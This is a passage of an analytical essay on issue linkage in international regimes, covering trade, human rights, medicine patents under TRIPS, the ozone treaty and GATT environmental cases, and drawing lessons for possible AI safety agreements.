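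Linkage can also work by changing who lobbies at home. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American farm trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. Governments have found farm trade especially hard to open up. Farmers who benefit from protection lobby hard to keep it, while industrial exporters normally have little reason to care about farm tariffs. When a negotiation ties the two sectors together, the exporters gain only if farm protection also falls, so they lobby for that too. Davis found that both Japan and Europe opened their farm markets more when an institution, such as a formal round of trade talks, linked farm and industrial issues. She argues that the institution matters because it makes the link credible.

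Davis compared negotiations by the same governments in different settings, which removes many differences between countries. But governments choose the setting. A government that was already planning farm reform might prefer a broad round of talks, where it could show its farmers some gains for industry in return. Davis also inferred linkage from the setting of the talks rather than from the offers negotiators made. Her case studies help because they follow the lobbying in individual negotiations.

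Davis's earlier working paper, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001), examined a second way to open farm markets, which was to argue that a country's farm policy broke international trade law. This requires no exchange of concessions, but the other government must already have accepted the law in question. Few such laws exist for catastrophic AI risk.

The lobbying effect could plausibly occur in AI. If American chipmakers could sell to China only under a safety agreement, they would have a strong reason to want one. But they would have just as strong a reason to want terms that China could easily meet. In farm trade, Davis found that linkage was associated with larger reforms, but Poast did not measure whether it led to weaker promises between allies. He counted an alliance as a success whether its terms were strict or vague.

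### Human-rights conditions and repression

Preferential trade agreements give members better access to one another's markets than other countries receive, and some include human-rights standards. In *Trading Human Rights*, Hafner-Burton (2005) calls these standards hard if a member can lose benefits for violating them, and soft if the agreement only states them. She also counts as preferential agreements schemes in which a rich economy lowers its tariffs without asking for the same in return.

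Her main analysis covers 176 states between 1976 and 2002, with 2,244 observations, each for one country in one year. She measured repression on a five-level scale based on Amnesty International's reports of killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. She tested whether states in a hard agreement were less repressive the following year than other states with similar past repression, democracy, income, trade and population density.

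Membership in a hard agreement had a coefficient of −0.255, so the odds of a state falling into a more repressive category were about 22 per cent lower. The effect was modest. For a state at the second-worst level, the chance of improving by one level within a year rose from 39 to 44 per cent, and the chance of slipping to the worst level fell from 9 to 7 per cent. Ratifying the main human-rights treaties had no detectable effect.

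Hafner-Burton concludes that hard standards work and soft ones do not, but her figures support only the first half. The coefficient for soft standards in the same analysis was −0.265, slightly larger in magnitude than the one for hard standards. The estimate was less precise, probably in part because fewer states belonged to soft agreements, so it was not statistically significant. Hard standards did have the larger coefficient when she used two other measures of repression. Even so, the results are weak evidence that the threat of losing benefits makes the difference.

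Hafner-Burton gives several examples in which such a threat seems to have worked. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the European Community set aside 22 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for reconstruction under its Lomé trade and aid agreement, on condition that the new government respected basic rights. When the Rwandan army then massacred people while clearing a refugee camp, the Community withheld the money until the government agreed, in 1995, to prosecute those responsible. The leverage was aid, which Rwanda badly needed, rather than market access. She also notes failures, including China and Russia, where she says their partners lacked the political will to apply real pressure.

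Selection is the main threat to her result. She reports that repressive states were about as likely as others to join hard agreements, after controlling for factors such as democracy and income. But she also found that more democratic states were more likely to join, and democracies tend to repress less. Also, 88 per cent of the states in hard agreements had a trade agreement with the EU. The estimate barely changed when she controlled for the number of such agreements, but she had few cases for judging what hard standards achieve without the EU.

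In *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited* (2012), Spilker and Böhmelt argue that selection explains the whole effect. In their view, a government that expects to violate a hard standard will refuse to sign it, because signing would put its reputation and trade benefits at risk. Its partner will also avoid the standard, since it would later have to choose between ignoring a violation and disrupting its own trade. Hard standards would then appear mainly in agreements where violations were unlikely anyway.

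They illustrate this with the EU's agreement with Chile, which contained hard standards, and its agreement with Egypt, which they say did not mention human rights. The Egypt example is doubtful, because Hafner-Burton names the EU's Mediterranean association agreements, which include Egypt's, as a case of hard standards. The selection argument is also weaker where a powerful economy insists on the same clause in every agreement, because a repressive government may then sign to avoid losing the trade.

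Spilker and Böhmelt could not obtain Hafner-Burton's data, so they built their own dataset, covering 174 countries and 249 trade agreements from 1977 to 2009. Using her method, they found an effect similar to hers. They then matched each of the 1,377 observations with a hard agreement to an observation without one, looking for similar levels of trade, democracy and ratification of human-rights treaties. The effect disappeared in the matched data. Their four estimates ranged from −0.123 to +0.191, and none differed significantly from zero.

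This result seriously challenges the original finding, but it does not prove that hard standards have no effect. The estimate of −0.123 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.54 to +0.30, which includes Hafner-Burton's −0.255, though the comparison is only approximate because the two analyses handle past repression differently. The matching was also incomplete, since Spilker and Böhmelt did not match on past repression and the two groups still differed in how many human-rights treaties they had ratified. The safest conclusion is that hard standards have at most a small average effect, and perhaps none.

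### Conditions that seem to have worked

The evidence on alliances is more favourable to linkage. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, studied buffer states, which lie between two countries that are at war or have recently fought each other, as Poland did between the world wars. Such states are often invaded, so an ally that promises to defend one may be tempted to abandon it. Poast's dissertation reports that buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and fewer attacks by third parties than other buffer states, and that their allies broke the terms less often.

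Poast chose these states as a hard case. He reasons that if trade provisions can make such a risky promise credible, they should help almost anywhere. But allies may add trade provisions when they already value the relationship and intend to protect it. Trade also gives an ally a reason to defend its partner, since an invasion would interrupt that trade. The pattern therefore does not show that any ally kept its promise for fear of losing trade benefits.

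Environmental clauses offer some of the best evidence that conditions in trade agreements can change outcomes. Trade agreements can speed up deforestation because farmers clear land to grow crops for export. Abman, Lundberg and Ruta (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements*, used satellite images to measure forest loss after agreements took effect. They found that loss increased under agreements without forest-related provisions, and that such provisions limited it. A 2021 version of their study estimated an average reduction of about 23 per cent.

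Abman and colleagues combined matching with a method called triple differences to deal with selection. In this method, a researcher usually measures the change in forest loss after an agreement takes effect, then subtracts the change over the same period in comparable places that the agreement did not affect. The researcher does this separately for agreements with and without forest provisions, and the difference between the two results is the estimated effect of the provisions. For example, if forest loss rises by 10 per cent more than in comparable places under agreements without the provisions, but by only 2 per cent more under agreements with them, the provisions are estimated to have prevented an increase of 8 percentage points.

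This method removes the effects of fixed differences between countries, such as climate, and of worldwide changes, such as a rise in crop prices. It can't remove the effects of other changes that coincide with the provisions. If a new government accepted a forest clause and also hired more forest rangers for its own reasons, the rangers' effect would be wrongly attributed to the clause. Still, the design is stronger than Hafner-Burton's, and the satellite data don't depend on what governments or campaigners choose to report.

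The forest and human-rights results may differ because the studies used different methods, but there are also practical reasons to expect different effects. Forest clauses address harm that the trade agreement itself helps to cause, so the linkage is substantive. A government that protects a forest usually gives up some farm income. Ending repression may weaken a ruler's hold on power, and few trade benefits are worth that to someone who fears losing office.

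### Costs to the trade regime

A link can also harm the issue that provides the reward. The United States and the EU have given some countries lower tariffs partly in exchange for cooperation on matters such as labour standards, the environment and intellectual property. The value of this reward depends on the tariffs other countries pay. If the general tariff is 10 per cent and a partner pays nothing, the partner has a 10-point advantage over its competitors. If the general tariff falls to 4 per cent, the advantage shrinks to 4 points, and the threat of removing it weakens.

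In the model from Limão's 2007 paper, *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block*, this gives the large country a reason to keep its other tariffs high, which slows progress towards freer trade for everyone.

Limão looked for this effect in the tariff cuts of the Uruguay Round. *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (2006) uses detailed data on American tariffs, and his later work with Baybars Karacaovali does the same for the EU. These studies compare products that partners could export on preferential terms with products they could not. His review of this research, *Preferential vs. Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, reports that the preferential agreements of both the United States and the EU held back their general tariff cuts in the round.

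Comparing products within one economy avoids many of the problems of comparing countries, but products differ too. An industry with powerful lobbyists may have kept its high tariff with or without preferences. A later analysis of American imports, *Preferential trade agreements*, supports a narrower version of the claim. It found that preferences held back cuts in the ceilings the United States accepts on its general tariffs, but only for goods that received full preference. This fits Limão's explanation, because once a partner pays no tariff, the United States can't restore the partner's advantage by lowering that tariff further.

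By contrast, Estevadeordal and colleagues (2008) found that preferential agreements in South America encouraged countries to cut their general tariffs as well. Countries that sign agreements with more provisions beyond tariffs also seem to make larger general cuts. Limão's result is therefore a warning about two very large economies that used market access to obtain cooperation, rather than a general rule about trade agreements.

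### Signing, conduct and harm to the partner regime

People who argue about linkage often conflate three findings: that it helps governments sign agreements, that it changes what they do afterwards, and that it leaves the other regime unharmed. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. If Spilker and Böhmelt are right, governments most readily accept the conditions that require the least change, so terms that make signing more likely can make a change in conduct less likely.

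The finding on signatures probably carries over best to AI, because it depends on one side wanting something the other can provide, and because Poast's evidence comes from negotiations about national security. But those negotiations were between would-be allies, whereas the United States and China are rivals. His 36-point estimate is also an average over many talks, and an agreement on advanced AI may depend on a single negotiation between Washington and Beijing. The effect of an offer there would depend on how much China wants American chips at the time. The difference between Poast's results before and after 1860 suggests that the value of an offer can change completely within a few decades, and the value of a particular chip can fall much faster.

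Claims that linkage changes conduct apply less well to AI. Hafner-Burton's successful examples mostly involve small or poor countries that depended on Europe, and she lists China among the failures. AI commitments can also be harder to verify. Satellites can show whether a forest is standing, and human-rights groups can interview victims. Satellites can also reveal a large data centre, but they can't show whether the company inside ran a dangerous-capability test properly and acted on the result. Clauses protecting forests are therefore a better model for limits on data centres than for promises to test models carefully.

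The speed of improvement also matters. Hafner-Burton found that repression usually changed by no more than one level from one year to the next, and researchers had decades of data in which to detect a small average improvement. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. A condition that slightly raised the chance of improvement each year might be worthwhile for human rights, but a similar effect on AI testing might be too slow to prevent a catastrophe.

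Limão's tariff results give some support to the concern that using chip licences as a reward would harm the partner regime by keeping export controls too tight. The parallel is uncertain, because chip controls also serve military aims that ordinary tariffs do not. Limão's studies measured only the harm to trade, and did not address the more serious danger for AI, that negotiators would weaken the safety terms to protect a valuable trade deal.

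## Medicine patents and public health: an issue nested in trade law

Since the 1990s, trade law has required governments to protect patents, an obligation that the WTO can enforce with sanctions. Public health entered trade law only as a reason for exceptions to that obligation, and governments have argued ever since about how far the exceptions go. The dispute is one of the fullest tests of what happens to a concern when it is nested in a regime built for another purpose.

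### How patents entered the WTO

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to make and sell an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how it works. Until 1995, the main international patent rules were in treaties overseen by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. Those treaties had no effective penalty for breaches and let countries refuse patents on medicines. *A one-time-only combination* (Weber and Mills, 2010) reports that 40 countries gave medicines no patent protection before the Uruguay Round of trade talks.

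Drug companies lobbied the US government to put intellectual property on the agenda of the Uruguay Round. This moved the issue from an agency with weak enforcement to a trade body with strong enforcement, a tactic known as forum shifting. The result was the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which governments signed in 1994. TRIPS requires WTO members to grant patents in all fields of technology, including medicines, for at least 20 years from the date of application.

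Governments had to accept or reject the Uruguay Round agreements as a package. A country that refused TRIPS would have had to stay out of the WTO and give up the secure market access that members enjoy. Many developing countries also wanted other parts of the package, such as the end of textile quotas, and hoped that common rules would protect them from American trade threats over patents.

A WTO member that breaks TRIPS can face higher tariffs on exports unrelated to patents. The United States filed a WTO complaint against India in 1996, arguing that India had no proper system for receiving drug patent applications. India lost and changed its law in 1999.

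Patent holders therefore gained protection in more countries and a way to enforce it. Developing countries had to comply by 2005, but the least-developed countries, a United Nations category for the poorest, received more time. *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell, 2010) describes the domestic changes that TRIPS required as "profound and costly". Oxfam's *Cut the Cost* argued that large drug companies in rich countries would gain, while patients and public health services would pay higher prices.

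Oxfam was campaigning against the rules, and higher prices also help pay for research. But Weber and Mills quote the World Health Organization (WHO) as saying that patents may contribute little or nothing to innovation in developing countries with small markets. Those countries paid more for new medicines without gaining much of a research industry.

### From a trade rule to a health emergency

In 1996, combinations of antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from multiplying, became available in rich countries. The AIDS death rate there fell by 84 per cent within four years. The drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year, far more than the worst-affected African countries could afford.

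South Africa passed a law in 1997 to make medicines cheaper. The next year, a group of mostly multinational drug companies sued the government, arguing in part that the law violated TRIPS. They dropped the case in 2001 after protests around the world. *"Rights" and wrongs* (Forman, 2008) argues that the case transformed the global approach to AIDS treatment in sub-Saharan Africa because campaigners combined human-rights claims with public action.

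Developing countries were also moving the patent debate to bodies more sympathetic to them. *Regime Shifting* (Helfer, 2004) traces this movement into the regimes for biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. There, governments questioned the existing patent rules and developed alternatives. The WHO published a guide in 1997 on complying with TRIPS while limiting its effect on access to medicines. In 2001, the United Nations Commission on Human Rights recognised access to medicines during pandemics as part of the right to health.

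Neither body could change TRIPS or shield a country from trade sanctions, but their statements helped because governments could cite them when they took the argument back to the WTO. *Reframing the issue* (Odell and Sell, 2006) studies how developing countries and campaigners there presented patents as a matter of public health, after the drug industry had long presented them as protection against theft. It concludes that a coalition without obvious power won significant and unexpected gains against large companies and their governments.

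Other events helped the coalition. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which made it harder to deny the same power to countries with far larger epidemics. The United States and the European Union wanted to launch a new round of trade talks that November in Doha, Qatar, and needed the consent of developing countries. Reframing the issue may have been essential, but we can't tell from this case whether it would have worked without this leverage.

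In the *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001), ministers at Doha agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" members from protecting public health. They also confirmed that each government may decide when to override a patent and what counts as a national emergency. The least-developed countries did not have to grant or enforce medicine patents until 2016, a deadline that WTO members later extended to at least 2033.

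The Declaration did not change the text of TRIPS. Twenty years later, the South Centre (2021), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, argued that the Declaration should count as a later agreement on what TRIPS means. On that view, a WTO panel would have to take it into account when interpreting the patent rules.

### Making a medicine for another country

A compulsory licence is a government's permission to make or import a patented product without the patent holder's consent. Under Article 31 of TRIPS, an applicant must normally first ask the patent holder for a licence on reasonable commercial terms. A government can skip this request in an emergency or for public non-commercial use, such as supplying state clinics. The patent holder must also receive adequate payment.

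Article 31(f) also requires production under such a licence to be mainly for the domestic market. Suppose a country without a drug industry wants a cheap copy of an HIV drug patented in Canada. A Canadian company would need a compulsory licence to make it, but Canada could not grant one for production mainly for export. The countries least able to make their own medicines therefore benefited least from compulsory licensing.

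Ministers at Doha recognised the problem but did not solve it. On 30 August 2003, governments agreed to waive Article 31(f) under a special system with four main steps:

1. The importing country tells the WTO which medicine it needs and how much. Unless it is a least-developed country, it must also explain why it can't make enough itself.
2. If the medicine has a patent in the importing country, that country grants a compulsory licence, or states that it will.
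3. The exporting country grants its own compulsory licence for the requested quantity and notifies the WTO. The patent holder receives payment in the exporting country only.
4. The manufacturer marks the product to distinguish it from the patent holder's version and publishes details of each shipment online.

The WTO does not have to approve any of these steps. In 2005, governments agreed to make the system permanent by adding Article 31bis to TRIPS, but two-thirds of members had to accept the amendment before it could take effect. The American Society of International Law's *Canadian-made Drugs for Rwanda* reported that only 12 of 151 members had accepted it when Rwanda first used the system in 2007. The amendment took effect in 2017.

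Rwanda wanted to buy TriAvir, a tablet combining three HIV drugs, from the Canadian company Apotex. Knowledge Ecology International, an American advocacy group, published Canada's 2010 statement to the WTO, which gives the dates and quantities.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | Apotex submits the drug to Canada's health regulator |
| June 2006 | The regulator completes its review, but no country has yet ordered the drug |
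| July 2007 | Apotex asks three patent holders for licences, and Rwanda notifies the WTO that it wants 15.6 million tablets |
| September 2007 | Canada grants the compulsory licence 15 days after Apotex applies |
| October 2007 | Rwanda opens a public tender for the contract |
| May 2008 | Apotex announces that it has won the tender |
| September 2008 | Apotex ships 6,785,000 tablets |
| September 2009 | Apotex ships another 7,628,000 tablets |

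The two shipments totaled about 14.4 million tablets, enough to treat just under 20,000 people for a year at the usual dose of two a day. The first shipment came fourteen months after Rwanda's notification, and the second came a year after that.

Canada argued that the system worked well because its own licensing procedure took just over two months. It attributed the rest of the delay to the lack of an importing country, the tender in Rwanda, and the time needed to make the drug. Weber and Mills place more emphasis on developing countries' fear of retaliation by drug companies and trading partners. They think having to announce an order publicly exposes a country to pressure before it receives any medicine.

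Some evidence supports Canada's view that demand was low. A Médecins Sans Frontières campaigner, quoted by Cronin in Intellectual Property Watch, pointed out that Rwanda was already importing generic drugs, which are copies made by companies other than the original producer. But low demand can't explain Bolivia's case. Bolivia notified the WTO in May 2021 of a specific need for imports, and no exporting country issued a licence in response. The WTO Secretariat's 2026 transparency report on TRIPS, which lists every notification through the end of 2025, shows that Canada's licence for Rwanda is still the only one for export.

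### Wider use of the exceptions

Governments have used other exceptions in TRIPS far more often. In *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities*, 't Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues (2018) searched procurement records, licences and legal notices from 2001 to 2016 and found 176 cases, across 89 countries, where governments took or considered steps to obtain cheaper generic medicines. An earlier database had listed only 34 possible compulsory licences in 26 countries.

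In 100 of the cases, a government considered or granted a compulsory licence, including licences for its own use. Governments went ahead in 81 of these cases. In another 11, the patent holder avoided the licence by cutting the price, donating the drug or voluntarily letting a generic company supply it. The threat of a licence can therefore lower prices even when a government never grants one.

In 40 more cases, governments relied on the exemption for least-developed countries. The total of 176 slightly overstates the use of TRIPS exceptions, because 32 cases involved other measures. In 26 of the 32, governments told suppliers that no relevant patent existed, though one did exist in 22 of these cases.

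Most of these decisions were part of routine drug purchasing and attracted little publicity, which helps explain why earlier researchers had missed them. Of the 176 cases, 137 concerned HIV and related diseases, and only 12 concerned cancer. Governments had the same legal rights over cancer drugs, but they lacked comparable international funding for cancer treatment and a campaign on the scale of the one for HIV, so legal permission alone was probably not enough.

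### What made HIV drugs cheaper

In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a generic combination for about $350 per patient per year, at least 96 per cent below the earlier prices. This first and largest fall came nine months before the Doha Declaration, so the Declaration can't have caused it. India did not yet grant patents on medicines themselves, and the fall shows how much cheaper the drugs could be where patents did not block competition.

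Weber and Mills report that the price of the first generation of HIV treatment fell by 99 per cent after 2000. They cite the legal scholar Heinz Klug, who found that prices fall by 70 to 90 per cent only when at least three generic companies compete.

Funding for AIDS treatment also increased quickly, with new money from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and from the US government's AIDS programme. The Global Fund encouraged countries to use the TRIPS exceptions to get the lowest price. By 2008, generics made up 95 per cent by volume of the HIV drugs that international donors paid for.

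't Hoen and colleagues conclude that this funding largely explains why governments used the exceptions more often after 2003, and that the exceptions helped sustain generic competition. They do not estimate how much of the price fall was due to the funding and how much to the exceptions. Separating the two would be difficult because donors paid for a large market and the exceptions protected suppliers from being sued for serving it.

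The use of exceptions for HIV drugs declined after 2008, but generic supply did not. Patent holders increasingly granted voluntary licences, often under the threat of compulsory ones. In 2010, the new Medicines Patent Pool began negotiating voluntary licences for many countries at once. By 2016, 93 per cent of people taking HIV drugs used generic versions.

### Pressure outside the exceptions

A government can follow WTO rules and still be punished for overriding a patent. When Thailand issued a compulsory licence for an HIV drug made by Abbott Laboratories, the company refused to launch several newer drugs there. In 2007 and 2008, the United States also put Thailand on its Priority Watch List of countries whose patent policies it objects to. According to Third World Resurgence, a magazine that campaigns for wider access to medicines, Thailand saved $370 million over five years by using generic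 versions of seven patented medicines.

In 2016, Colombia considered a compulsory licence for the cancer drug imatinib. According to 't Hoen and colleagues, American officials threatened to withdraw financial support for the country's peace process. The exception protected Colombia from losing a WTO case, but it didn't cover threats to aid. The threat was tactical linkage, since the price of a cancer drug has no bearing on a peace settlement.

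Rich countries have also used forum shifting to regain what they conceded in the WTO. *Back to Bilateralism?* describes later bilateral agreements as a way to roll back the gains that TRIPS had given developing countries. Such agreements often extend patents beyond 20 years to make up for slow drug approvals. Many also stop generic companies, for several years, from relying on the original manufacturer's clinical trials. A government may accept these terms to get better access to the American or European market.

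Under the most-favoured-nation rule in TRIPS, a country that gives American companies stronger patent protection must usually give the same protection to companies from every other WTO member. There is no similar rule for exceptions to patent protection. If a country signs a bilateral agreement that gives up its right to use an exception, the Doha Declaration does not restore that right.

A disagreement over digital trade has also removed a safeguard for medicines policy. Under WTO law, a government can sometimes complain that another member's lawful action has denied it a benefit it expected from an agreement. Members had long suspended these "non-violation" complaints for TRIPS, because companies might press their governments to use them against price controls or compulsory licences. At the WTO's March 2026 conference in Yaoundé, some developing countries tied the length of this suspension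 to that of a ban on customs duties for digital transmissions, which the United States wanted to make permanent. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* reports that ministers agreed to extend neither and sent both questions back to Geneva.

The practical effect is uncertain. The South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) argues that non-violation complaints still do not apply to TRIPS. *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) suggests that a complaint against price controls on medicines would probably not be easy to win. Even so, a government deciding whether to issue a licence must now consider a legal risk it did not face before the conference.

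### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed waiving a range of TRIPS rules for products used to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19. In June 2022, WTO members adopted a much narrower decision on vaccines. It lets eligible countries export any share of the vaccines they make under a compulsory licence, without meeting the conditions of the 2003 system. It also clarifies that protecting clinical-trial data need not prevent this production.

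The decision applies until 17 June 2027. Countries that use it are supposed to inform the WTO, and none had done so by the end of 2025. The worst vaccine shortages had passed by mid-2022, which shows that the WTO took too long to help in the emergency for which members had designed the exception. The lack of use therefore does not prove that the terms were unworkable.

Governments also negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, within the WHO. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted it on 20 May 2025 but left the most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and benefits, for an annex. Countries want dangerous viruses and their genetic sequences shared quickly so that companies can develop vaccines. Many developing countries want guaranteed access to those vaccines in return. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because it could not afford the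 vaccines that foreign companies made from them.

The exchange has held up the treaty, because the Pandemic Agreement does not open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex. In May 2026, the Assembly extended the talks by a year (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). A central dispute is whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts for manufacturers or only minimum terms, which would leave the WHO to negotiate the rest with each company. After two weeks of talks that ended on 13 November 2026, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

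Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that linking vaccine sharing to pathogen access gives developing countries little leverage, because a company that does not want to share can often get the same virus or sequence from another source. Love would instead attach the obligation to the authorisation and sale of the finished product, where governments have more power over manufacturers. His proposal would work best in large markets, since a company might not apply to sell in a small one.

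### Implications for AI safety

Trade law made patent protection an obligation, while public health had to rely on exceptions. Governments could write AI safety into trade law in either form. If it were an obligation, every member would have to make developers test powerful models before release, and a country that did not could lose market access. If it were an exception, a member could block a foreign AI service that failed its tests but would have to defend the decision if another member complained.

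Governments carried out their plans for cheaper medicines in 152 cases, which suggests that the exceptions were valuable. But health advocates had to win them one at a time, and a clear legal right did not stop powerful countries from applying pressure elsewhere. AI safety could end up in the same position. For example, if a trade agreement barred governments from demanding a company's source code, a safety inspector might need an exception to examine a model.

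AI differs from medicines because health advocates wanted freedom from an existing rule, while reducing catastrophic AI risk calls for a new one. A country that issues a compulsory licence can help its own patients without waiting for others to act. A country that keeps a dangerous AI model off its own market may still be harmed if a developer elsewhere releases the model or loses control of it. A version of the Doha Declaration for AI could therefore protect governments that wanted to regulate, but it would not make others regulate.

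TRIPS itself is closer to what an AI safety treaty would need, because it made governments change their domestic laws. It also stayed in force through bitter disputes over AIDS and COVID-19, partly because a country could not leave it without leaving the WTO. But TRIPS had the support of a rich industry that expected to profit from it, and its standards resembled laws that the leading economies already had. AI developers would bear much of the cost of compulsory testing, and governments have no comparable body of settled law to copy.

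AI safety rules would also be harder to enforce than patent rules. A drug company loses sales when someone copies its product, so it has a reason to find breaches and press its government to act. Nobody has as direct a stake in whether a foreign AI laboratory tests its models carefully. A trade panel can also read a country's patent law, but it would struggle to judge whether a safety test had been made too easy.

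Trade law also changes slowly. Governments agreed on Article 31bis in 2005 and needed more than eleven years to bring it into force, although its terms were already in use under the 2003 waiver. AI models change much faster, so if negotiators put safety tests into a trade agreement, they would need to let a technical body update the tests without a vote by the whole membership.

Love's objection to the pathogen annex applies less to advanced chips. A virus can spread to many countries and its genetic sequence is easy to copy, while only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. A government that controls chip exports therefore has more leverage than one that controls virus samples. That leverage weakens if the buyer can smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad or build its own chip industry. Conditions on the sale of AI services would avoid this problem, but they would not cover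 a model that a developer used only internally.

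## Environmental protection and the trade regime

In the medicines dispute, health advocates had to defend their policies as exceptions to trade rules. Environmentalists have often had to do the same, but governments have also written environmental treaties that use trade restrictions. Both arrangements have existed for more than thirty years, long enough to compare their effects on the environment.

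### Trade bans in the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. They do the same damage wherever they escape. A country that kept making them could therefore undo some of other countries' cuts and still benefit from the rest.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with this problem partly through trade. *Article 4*, the trade section, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme, required members to ban CFC imports from non-members from 1 January 1990. Its original wording also barred developing-country members from exporting CFCs to non-members from 1993, and provided for bans on imported products containing CFCs. A country outside the treaty could avoid the bans if the members agreed that it was complying fully.

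*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note for negotiators of a plastics treaty, describes such provisions as meant to encourage countries to join and to stop outsiders from free riding. In his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett explains how the ozone treaty's trade bans could do this. Each country that joined made staying out more costly for the rest, because they lost another trading partner.

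Suppose there are ten countries of equal size. Phasing out CFCs costs each country 1.5 more than the benefit it gets from its own cuts. Whenever one country is a member and another is not, the ban costs each of them 0.5. The last country to decide then faces these losses:

| Other countries that have joined | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
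| 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The country stays out if there are fewer than six other members and joins if there are more than six, as will any other country like it. A grant of 1 towards the cost of the phase-out would lower this tipping point from six to five. The Protocol also guarded against starting too small, since it could not take effect until at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

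Members also had a reason to carry out the threat. If they had kept buying CFCs from outsiders, factories could have moved abroad and members would have paid for cuts that achieved little.

The Protocol became the first treaty that every member of the United Nations ratified. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, counted 163 ratifications in 1997, and the last came in 2009. Trade bans are one explanation, but there are others. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes at higher prices once governments restricted CFCs. The US government also estimated that the country would gain far more than it spent on cutting CFCs, even if it acted alone. The United States would probably have made deep cuts without any trade ban.

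Cheap substitutes explain less about why countries that did not make them joined the Montreal Protocol. Accounts of the treaty often cite South Korea, which had planned to expand CFC production but joined in 1992, when its exporters risked losing access to rich markets. India and China had large home markets and could more easily stay out. They joined only after other governments offered money, China in 1991 and India in 1992. According to Gallagher, sixty countries renegotiated the Protocol in London in June 1990 and created a fund to cover poorer members' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Poorer members already had ten additional years to comply.

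The bans, the fund and the substitutes all arrived within a few years, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Most plausibly, substitutes made the cuts affordable, the bans kept production from moving to outsiders, and the fund won over the large developing countries. Barrett's broader review of treaties supports giving the bans some credit. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) reports that Barrett found very few treaties on global problems that made countries do much more than they would have done alone, and that those few included penalties from outside the treaty's subject. With so few successes, however, it is hard to rule out that these treaties succeeded because they dealt with easier problems.

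### Dolphins, turtles and Article XX

Governments also restrict trade under their own environmental laws, without a treaty behind them. They may then have to justify the restriction under Article XX of the GATT, which lists the general exceptions to its rules. Two of its paragraphs matter most for the environment:

- Paragraph (b) covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health".
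- Paragraph (g) covers measures "relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources", if the government also restricts production or consumption at home.

The opening clause, which lawyers call the chapeau, also bars governments from applying a measure in a way that amounts to disguised protectionism or arbitrary discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail.

In the eastern Pacific, yellowfin tuna swim beneath dolphins, and fishing crews catch the tuna by surrounding the dolphins with nets. An American law limited how many dolphins the US fleet could kill and banned tuna from countries whose fleets killed dolphins at more than 1.25 times the American rate. After the United States banned Mexican tuna, Mexico complained, and a GATT panel ruled in its favour in 1991.

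GATT lets a government apply its domestic product rules to imports, but the panel held that this covered only rules about the product itself. The fishing method does not change the tuna as a product, so the panel treated the American measure as a forbidden import ban. It also decided that paragraphs (b) and (g) did not cover animals or resources outside the importing country's jurisdiction. The panel feared that otherwise any government could dictate policies to its trading partners, and only countries with identical laws could count on access to each other's markets.

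Finally, the panel found that the ban would have failed even without that territorial limit, because the United States had not shown that it had exhausted other options, such as negotiating an agreement. The standard was also unpredictable, because Mexico's permitted dolphin kill rate depended on how many dolphins the American fleet killed over the same period. Mexican officials therefore could not know at any given time whether their fleet was complying.

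In 1994, a second panel ruled against the United States in a case brought by the European Union and the Netherlands. Charnovitz (1994), in *Dolphins and Tuna*, calls this report Dolphin II. The panel dropped the strict territorial limit and accepted that a government could protect dolphins on the high seas by regulating its own citizens and ships. But it held that no government could use an embargo to make other governments change policies within their own jurisdiction (Raghavan 1994). Neither report became binding, because under the old GATT a single government could block a panel's findings.

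The WTO removed that veto in 1995. The next major case concerned sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. American shrimp boats had to fit turtle excluder devices, trapdoors that let turtles escape. A 1989 law, Section 609, banned shrimp imports from countries without comparable protection. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged it.

In 1998, the WTO Appellate Body ruled that governments are not always barred from making market access depend on another country's policies. It observed that such conditions may be a common feature of the measures Article XX permits, and that ruling them all out would make most of the article's exceptions useless. It also held that a panel must first decide whether a measure falls under one of the listed paragraphs, and only then whether the government has applied it fairly under the chapeau.

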